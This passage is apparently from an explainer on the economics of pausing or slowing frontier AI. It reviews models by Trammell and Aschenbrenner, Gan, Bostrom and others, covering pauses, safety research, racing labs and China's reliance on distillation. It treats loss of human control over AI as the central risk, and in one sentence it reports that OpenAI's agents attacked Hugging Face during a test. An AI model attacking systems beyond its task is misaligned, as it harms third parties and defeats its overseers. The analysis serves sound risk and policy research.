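In an illustrative calibration, γ is 1.5, growth is 2 percent a year and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent today. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then declines, in the long run by roughly 0.4 percent of its level each year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of exposure. Permanently doubling growth would halve the time spent at every level of technology and raise the chance to at least 80 percent.

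By the same arithmetic, delaying all technology by one year would lower the chance of survival by about 0.07 percentage points. If the delay also cut the danger from AI by even 0.2 percentage points, survival would become more likely overall. The 0.07-point loss would be smaller if only AI slowed and other protective technologies, such as vaccines, kept advancing, though it might be larger if AI would have provided the best protection.

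Trammell and Aschenbrenner state three limits to their conclusion. Much of the benefit comes from the strict safety policies that richer societies adopt sooner, so the paper does not argue against regulation. For step hazards, faster progress can raise or lower the risk. The paper also assumes that governments eventually balance safety against consumption sensibly, so a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. For example, a government that fears a rival may keep taking risks however rich its people are.

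The response to step hazards depends on whether experiments can share safety measures. One wastewater monitoring system can detect an outbreak from any of several laboratories, so running many experiments at once lowers the cost of protection per experiment. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving because each laboratory needs its own. The model assumes that safety measures can be shared, which makes faster progress look safer than it would if most measures had to be repeated for every experiment.

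The wealth effect can also support putting safety ahead of faster growth. In his 2023 report on science and technological risk, Clancy reasons that safety may deserve more weight than speeding up growth if people care more about safety as they get richer. He suggests that directing research towards protective technologies for several years could be valuable if transformative AI is close. That would be differential progress in Ord's sense, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about advancing all technologies together.

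### What the result implies for slowing AI

In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a safest growth rate, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, speeding up brings more consumption and less total risk, so there is no trade-off. Above it, faster growth involves the trade-off that Jones studied.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, read the revised paper as a case against pausing AI and concluded that waiting "compounds" risk. The mathematics doesn't fully support that conclusion. According to a passage the newsletter quotes, faster growth raises step hazards if danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest rate is then finite, as in the last row of the table above, where normal progress is twice that rate. In such a case, slowing down can be the safest choice, although a permanent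 halt never is.

Whether AI is progressing faster or slower than the safest rate depends on how large the other dangers are. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the benefit of delaying superintelligence by a year with the risk of an extra year of exposure to other dangers. It assumes the delay would lower AI risk by about 1 percent. Using estimates by Ord, it puts the natural risks from an additional year, such as asteroids, at 0.0001 percent. The chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. On these numbers, the delay reduces risk several hundred times more than it adds.

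Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year is about a hundred times the nuclear figure. At that rate, a one-year delay would still prevent ten times as much risk as it added if it cut AI risk by a full percentage point. If it cut AI risk by less than a tenth of a point, it would add more risk than it prevented. The 2022 comparison also leaves out engineered pandemics, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as an example. Better AI could either worsen that danger or help prevent it.

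## How much safety does a delay buy, and when is it best taken?

A year's delay might cut the risk from AI by several percentage points or by nothing, depending on what people do with the year. They may find out whether the technology is harmful or find ways to make it safer, and economists have modelled both possibilities.

### Finding out whether a technology is harmful

If society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), adoption should start slowly and speed up. For example, suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful and, if it is, a 50 percent chance each year that the harm comes to light. After one year without evidence of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to 5.3 percent, and after two years to 2.7 percent. An industry where the harm would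 be five times the benefit can sensibly adopt the technology at once, but one where it would be 15 times the benefit should wait a year, and one where it would be 30 times the benefit should wait two.

In a 2025 paper, Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about a technology's harms by using it. This assumption generally favours faster adoption, because a society that only waits learns nothing about the harms.

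A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a technology would bring 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years if it is safe. There is again a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case full adoption would do 20 units of irreversible damage. The table shows the expected value of three policies.

| Policy | If a year of waiting reveals the harm | If only use reveals the harm |
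|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy for a year, then decide | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Waiting is the best policy if the harm becomes apparent with time alone, and the worst if it becomes apparent only when people use AI. The small trial does well in both cases, but only because a trial in a tenth of the economy is assumed to do a tenth of the damage. That assumption is plausible for job losses or bad medical advice, but much less so for a loss of human control over AI, which might spread far beyond the firms in the trial.

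Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so without rules it tends to go too fast. The firm may also know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

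Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst-case result. In each period, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information, and sets that as the firm's maximum. It updates the maximum as evidence arrives. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. If the firm knows more, it may go slower than the limit. In the model, this never hurts society, because the firm cares too little about harm, so anything bad enough to make it slow down would also make society want to slow down.

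Some taxes and other rules can match this guarantee, but a speed limit is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to fix the harm as well as discover it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, is roughly a speed limit of this kind. A pause of fixed length is not, because it doesn't adjust to what people learn along the way. The theorems don't give the right speed for AI, though, and they cover one firm without rivals.

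### When slowing down adds danger

A delay can make catastrophe more likely if nobody uses the extra time for safety. State hazard is the risk that builds up for as long as AI stays at a given level, and step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) traces this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless the danger of a step depends on how fast developers take it.

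Suppose AI has to pass through ten levels. Each month at a level carries a state hazard of 1 percent, and each step carries a hazard of 1 percent. At one level a month, the total hazard is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent (1 − e^(−0.2)). At half speed, the total is 0.3 and the chance is 26 percent. If the extra months let researchers halve both hazards, the chance falls to 14 percent. In this example, half speed is safer only if the extra time cuts the hazards by more than a third. (If hurrying makes the steps themselves more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, slowing down can help even without any safety research.)

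### What a month of delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan (not the Joshua Gans mentioned above) calculates how much a delay at the AI frontier could improve safety. His model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project judges that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both numbers as given and calls his results a scenario, not an estimate.

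In the model, an AI company running at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. A month of safety research at the 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all the hazard still to come.

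The 8.3 percent is the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it. Gan derives it from another AI Futures Project judgment, that strict outside limits on each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He assumes that such limits work like a 12-month pause at the start, then solves for the productivity of safety research that would produce that drop. He also assumes that money can't speed up safety research very much. Giving safety research all of the company's computing power, 20 times its usual share, makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

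A month's delay is then worth

value of a month = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the start of the period, a month's pause with the usual safety research would reduce that hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. The current model is still fairly harmless at that point, so pausing adds almost no risk.

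A month's pause stops reducing risk and starts adding to it after month 15.9. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, when research is fastest and the models are most capable. By then the existing model is itself dangerous, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The change comes at month 16.7 if the company sends the freed computing power to safety research, and at month 14.8 if it sends all of it to customers.

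### Learn first, then replay

Gan uses the model to test two promises that a regulator might want to make together. One is a ceiling on risk, which he sets at a hazard of about 0.05 a month, or roughly 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The other is to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model alone would be 57 times the ceiling, and bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus 12.

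Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, a company stops improving its models for up to a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, delayed by the length of the pause. After a year the company has four times as much computing power, so an eighth of it can do what half would have done at the start, and the rest can go to safety.

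Both promises hold under this strict version as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At exactly that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent with safety research at its fitted productivity, and it rises as that research weakens, reaching 93.5 percent at half the fitted value.

In exchange, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including all services in the first 30 months. The five-year loss looks small only because services grow so fast that the first two years make up about 7 percent of the total.

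If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, the required sacrifice falls to 4.1 percent. Under the policy with the smallest sacrifice, the company learns for 7.5 months, then devotes 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The remaining risk is again 8 percent, because Gan chose the policy that just meets the ceiling with the least sacrifice. At the same productivity, the strict version would leave a risk of 2 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let regulators ask for a smaller sacrifice.

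Two assumptions keep the cost low. The first is that AI stops improving once it reaches the final level, so the delayed company catches up completely, as with a postponed one-off gain. The second is that computing power keeps doubling whatever the rules are. A company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that, especially now that large technology companies are borrowing to build data centres. The 4.1 percent version is more realistic in this respect, because customers get services again after 7.5 months.

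The result also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. When Gan assumes 36 months instead of 18, the strict version reduces five-year services by 43 percent, and the version with the smallest loss at the fitted productivity reduces them by 6.1 percent.

### What if the starting risk is lower?

Many people think 75 percent is far too high, so Gan reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The last two match the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers. Safety research must be just as productive in each case, provided the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. With a 5 percent starting risk, the ceiling would have to be 0.0018 a month instead of 0.049.

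The policy then removes the same share of the hazard for the same loss of services, but removing that share is worth much less. The next table shows this for the policy that loses the fewest services at the fitted productivity. The last two columns give customers' expected services over five years, allowing for the chance of catastrophe, as a percentage of what they would get on a full-speed path with no catastrophe.

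| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with learn-then-replay | Expected services at full speed | Expected services with learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 8 percent | 25 | 88 |
| 25 percent | 1.7 percent | 75 | 94 |
| 10 percent | 0.6 percent | 90 | 95 |
| 5 percent | 0.3 percent | 95 | 96 |

At a starting risk of about 4 percent, the delay costs customers as much as it saves them. For the strict version, which costs 13 percent, the break-even risk is about 13 percent. These figures count only five years of AI services, so someone who also values lives or anything after the fifth year should accept the delay at much lower risks.

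Some safety can also come without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at its usual speed. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. Gan also tested other rules with the same budget, including some that slow capability research, and the best of them lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

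As the budget grows, slowing research becomes more attractive, because each further cut to customers' computing power hurts them more. Slowing research also costs less when research uses a larger share of a company's computing power, because freeing a given amount then requires a shorter delay. In Gan's model, slowing research costs less than cutting customers' computing power once research's share passes 64 percent. He reports that, according to one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

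### What different slowdowns buy

Gan's first paper also compares versions of the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing. He adjusts each to delay AI by at most a year, except the last, which causes no delay. The table shows by how many percentage points each lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, with safety research at its fitted productivity and at a quarter of that.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it |
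|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with the freed computing power going to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 | risk rises by 24.5 |
| Limit on which models may help with research | 6.8 | risk rises by 12.1 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, without delay | 29.1 | 7.4 |

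At the fitted productivity, a pause that uses some computing power for safety research produces more than four times as much safety as an equally long pause that sends all of it to customers. The AI Futures Project proposed sending it all to customers, which would be easier to check than a rule about safety research and would protect the companies' income.

The risk ceiling does badly because Gan assumes that a company meets it by slowing down whenever it gets too close, so the company spends many months with a dangerous model, just under the limit. Learn-then-replay also keeps risk under a ceiling, but the company does the safety research before its models become dangerous, which explains most of the gap between the two policies.

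If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the limit on research models raises it by 16.8, because they only lengthen the dangerous period. An early pause still lowers the chance by almost 5 points, because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If faster steps are more dangerous, the sudden catch-up after a pause could be the most dangerous part.

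### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Gan counts the AI services lost by waiting. Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on optimal timing, counts the deaths among people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He estimates that if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If AI added only 20 years of life, that threshold would fall to 33 percent.

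Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient might accept a dangerous operation and still prefer to wait a few months for a better surgeon. In his model, each year of safety work cuts the risk of a launch by some percentage, while people keep dying of other causes. The table shows the best waiting times in the simplest version of the model.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
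|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10 percent | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the needed improvement comes soon, and when safety improves very slowly, because waiting reduces risk only a little. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, and only if the starting risk is high.

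Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives a simpler rule. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m − m1) ÷ (m + r)

where m is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 the death rate afterwards and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. The starting risk doesn't appear, so it affects only how long the wait takes. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should launch once the risk is down to 19 percent. If it improves by 50 percent a year, they should wait until the risk is 3.4 percent.

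These thresholds are high partly because of a simplification. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m, at 1 in 40, so that people live another 40 years on average. But most people are young, and only about 1 in 130 dies each year. Suppose the starting risk is 20 percent and a year of safety work lowers it to 18 percent, which saves 2 people in 100. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 people in 100 die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay also loses about 2 in 100. At the actual death rate, fewer than 1 in 100 die during the year, and waiting is clearly better.

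With the actual death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, the best wait in this case is about ten years instead of eight months. If safety improves by 50 percent a year, the best wait is a little over four years instead of 2.6. The correction matters less if people expect AI to make life better as well as longer, because survivors then also lose something with each year of waiting. With a 20 percent risk, life twice as good after AI, and a 3 percent annual discount rate, Bostrom's figures imply an immediate launch, and the corrected ones imply a wait of a little over two years.

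Some of Bostrom's other refinements lengthen the best wait, and others shorten it. Discounting future years lengthens it on its own, because distant centuries of life count for less. Assuming that extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer also lengthens it. Effective treatments for ageing from another source would make the best wait much longer, because people would then be more likely to live through a delay of decades. Old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so anyone who gives their interests extra weight should want a shorter wait.

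### Early or late?

Bostrom also asks when a pause should happen. He argues that researchers can only study weaker systems before superintelligence exists, but once developers have a system ready to launch, they can test it directly and use its abilities for safety work. He assumes that this cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for another year, and between 2 and 10 percent a year after that.

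Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and pause just before using it widely. For example, superintelligence might be due in ten years with a launch risk of 20 percent. If people could build it sooner, the best plan would be to build it at once and then wait 1.3 years before using it widely. This is nearly the opposite of pacing, which slows development before the critical point.

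The best length for a pause comes almost directly from the assumed schedule of safety progress. Many of the best waits in Bostrom's results are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points when one phase of safety progress ends and a slower one begins. The results therefore show that people should pause while safety research is moving fast, but how long that will last is an assumption.

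Gan finds that a pause should normally start immediately. Under his usual assumptions, an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and a later one lowers it by less. Bostrom's argument for waiting matters in the model only if both safety research becomes about three times as productive by the end of the period and about half of what researchers learned early becomes useless for later models. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months, the best pause starts after 26 months and lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, compared with 44 for an immediate pause.

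The two models differ most over how dangerous a finished but unreleased system is. In Bostrom's, nearly all of the danger comes with the launch, so researchers can safely spend a year studying the system first. In Gan's, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists. Holding it for one month would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, even with the safety knowledge that a company moving at full speed would have built up. That figure depends on the scenario's assumptions, but the worry about unreleased systems is realistic, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

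Bostrom considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous once advanced AI exists. Doubling the yearly death rate slightly shortens many of the pauses he finds optimal. A much greater danger would shorten them further and strengthen the case for slowing down earlier.

Safety tests also change the best time to launch, because people don't know the launch risk in advance. When Bostrom adds tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one case, this shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. People are better off in both cases because the launch date responds to test results, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit adapts to new information.

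### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, although Bostrom's earlier work made them central to the case against extinction. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing the case for speed first and leaving the other side for later. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of what might be a more complex moral position, not defending the view as correct.

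Even people who care only about those alive today may reject the calculation. Häggström doubts that many would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution by assuming that extra years of life are worth less and less, but he assumes only a mild decline. His calculation also adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. Few people would call it a good outcome if 97 percent of people died and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, but the simplest model counts this as an improvement because the average would be 42 years instead of 40.

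Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Asking everyone would take time, so consent is a reason to delay even if waiting makes the technology no safer.

Bostrom says his results don't support any particular policy on their own, and he lists ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It might produce rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger, or cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to each other. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban. Neither his models nor Gan's include these risks, so the waits they calculate are for a pause that works as planned.

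## What changes if rivals do not slow down?

Gan and Bostrom calculate how long it is best to wait as if one decision set the pace of all AI development. In practice, several companies and at least two countries build frontier models, and the payoff is very different if only one of them slows down.

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its closest rival and stops for a year. After two months, customers can buy an equally good model from the rival, so they get later improvements two months late instead of twelve. If a year's delay to a 10 percent gain in output costs $3.1 trillion, this delay costs about $0.5 trillion. The company that stopped loses sales to its rival for the remaining ten months. The risk barely falls, because the world reaches each dangerous level of capability only two months later. In general,

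delay for the world = length of the pause or length of the lead, whichever is shorter

This assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. A rival that learns from the leader would slow down too, and both the delay and the safety gained would be larger.

Companies know that if they slow down and their rivals do not, they will bear the loss alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that countries may face the same trade-off.

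### What a lab gains by cutting safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but leaves less for making it safe.

A much simpler example, with two labs racing, shows the incentive to cut safety. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources it spent on speed. If both spend 25 percent on speed, each has a 37.5 percent chance of winning safely (half of 75 percent). If one lab cuts safety to raise its speed spending to 31 percent, its chance of winning safely rises by less than one percentage point, to 38.2 percent, while its rival's falls to 33.5 percent. The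 rival then speeds up as well, and both settle at spending a third of their resources on speed. Each lab then has a 33.3 percent chance of winning safely, and the risk of catastrophe has risen from 25 to 33 percent.

More labs make the race riskier, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find in their fuller model. In the example, five labs would each spend 44 percent on speed.

A credible promise to go slower makes rivals slow down too. If one lab binds itself to spending 25 percent on speed, the other's best response is 31 percent instead of 33, because it needs less speed to compete. The risk of catastrophe falls from 33 to 28 percent. UChicago Harris (2026) reports in its account of the paper that such a commitment can leave all the companies better off. In the example, though, most of the benefit goes to the rival, whose chance of winning safely rises by almost five percentage points,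 compared with 0.2 for the lab that made the promise. That lab would also do better by returning to about 33 percent once its rival had slowed, so rivals have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can enforce.

Companies may even race towards something that they expect to harm them. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 300 units, whoever builds it, and otherwise earns the winner 100. The winner then loses 20 on average. But if others will build it anyway, a company that drops out loses 90 on average, while one that stays in with an even chance of winning loses 55. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies race in this way once their number passes a critical threshold. Below that threshold, giving each company more resources lowers the risk, so limits on computing power could backfire in a race between very few labs. *Strategic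 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about countries, which may prefer a slim chance of controlling the technology as first mover to no chance as second.

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power used for research. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65 percent of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. In this model, the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September doesn't slow the labs, because it audits safety without limiting speed.

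### When rivals can see each other stop

Whether rivals follow when one company holds back depends on what they can observe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each permanently stop development. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other has stopped, both stop, because each knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

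If a company stops and its rival is slow to find out, the first company falls behind while the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then be rational for both, as it can when each thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it also reduces what a company loses by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent a joint stop, and only a large one makes it worthwhile to stop first.

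*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when AI capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety without government involvement. In between, either outcome is possible.

"High" here means high compared with the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 10 percent a year and keeping pace with safety would raise them by 5 percent. Pacing is in their joint interest only if racing has a hazard rate of more than 5 percent a year. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so they would accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their strongest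 models, since a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

### How long a leader can pause alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns from companies to countries. He keeps his earlier scenario, in which the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk, and adds a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also copies the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

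catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. A follower that copies nothing needs six months to close a six-month gap. If copying and research contribute equally, it needs about eight. If copying contributes about four times as much, it needs 12.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower catches up after 12 months, so that is the longest the leader can pause without losing its lead. Both this catch-up time and the leader's six-month lead are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. He calculated from them that copying must supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. He also assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

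The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. The middle column assumes the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability, for instance because it can then protect everyone from the other country's AI. The last column assumes the follower also goes through the whole dangerous period.

| Policy | First country to finish ends the danger | Both countries run to the end |
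|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7 percent | 79 percent |

In the middle column, a lone pause is almost as good as a joint pause of the same length, which leaves a risk of 27 percent. The leader spends the year on safety research, restarts with far more computing power and still finishes first. In the last column, pausing alone achieves almost nothing. Anyone who argues that a country can safely slow down alone therefore has to explain how it would contain its rival's AI afterwards.

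The kind of slowdown matters too. If the leader uses all its freed computing power to serve customers during the pause, the risk falls only from 80 to 71 percent and the follower overtakes. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the global risk to 97 percent, even though it lowers the leader's own. The ceiling slows the leader in the last and most dangerous months, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous AI.

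### How long an agreement can last

Two countries can pause for longer together than either could alone, but each has to worry that the other will secretly continue. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster the country that is behind could catch up by cheating. It would need 12 months if it broke the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months after a year of pausing, and 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more inspections to deter cheating, and eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

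In Gan's example, that point comes after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the countries never sign. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would again fail from the start.

These dates are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and control, and he chose the cost of monitoring as well. He assumed that governments see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, half of what his own scenario implies. If they saw 80 percent instead, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the agreement then holds only until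 month 10.

### How much China relies on American models

China is the follower that American policymakers worry about. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else.

American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese labs make up half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk thinks the total gain from following behind is slightly larger, because labs that wait a few months can also buy training data more cheaply and copy proven methods.

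If American labs kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power are riskier. A 13-month lead from a 16-fold advantage in computing power is about three months per doubling, so halving the computing power that American labs use for research would eventually shorten their lead by about three months. Cutting research's share of computing power from 50 to 5 percent, roughly what the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would do, would shorten it by about 11 months, leaving very little. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

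Other estimates of the lag are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months and reports that Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, thinks it could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it may now reach nine months. All of these estimates rely mostly on public release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

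Some early evidence also comes from this autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Chinese developer Z.AI then missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because of these safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented computing power abroad. The United States began restricting that access in the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while limits on computing power slow the training of new ones.

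### Who would get the lost revenue?

ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to reduce American labs' revenue, but doubts that Chinese labs would gain all of the lost revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Customers who need the best models have little reason to switch as long as Chinese models are weaker.

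Customers who care more about price have already begun to switch to rivals' models. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* reports that by July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, were Chinese models that anyone can download. A slowdown that narrowed the quality gap between these models and the leading ones would make price matter more.

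Even then, American companies would lose more revenue than Chinese companies would gain. If a customer replaces a $100 American service with a $20 Chinese one, American companies lose $100, Chinese companies gain $20, and the customer saves $80 but accepts a somewhat weaker model. Much of the lost revenue is therefore a transfer to customers, and counting all of it as a cost of delay would overstate that cost. The loss still matters to a government that wants the profits at home, and to labs that need them to pay for data centres.

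RAND contrasts two views of how long an early lead in AGI would last. If rivals can always invest and imitate, the lead erodes anyway, and giving up part of it by slowing down costs some temporary profit. If AGI lets a leader pull away permanently, a few months' delay could lead to far larger losses.

### Objections to relying on China's dependence

One objection is that Chinese labs also innovate. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, not distillation, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in research on model efficiency. ChinaTalk replies that labs with less computing power can run fewer experiments, so there is little reason to expect them to find such improvements faster.

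Copying also doesn't require access to a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Just knowing that something is possible can lead others to work hard on it. Once word of a breakthrough got out, keeping the model private would therefore delay Chinese labs by less than the time it stayed private.

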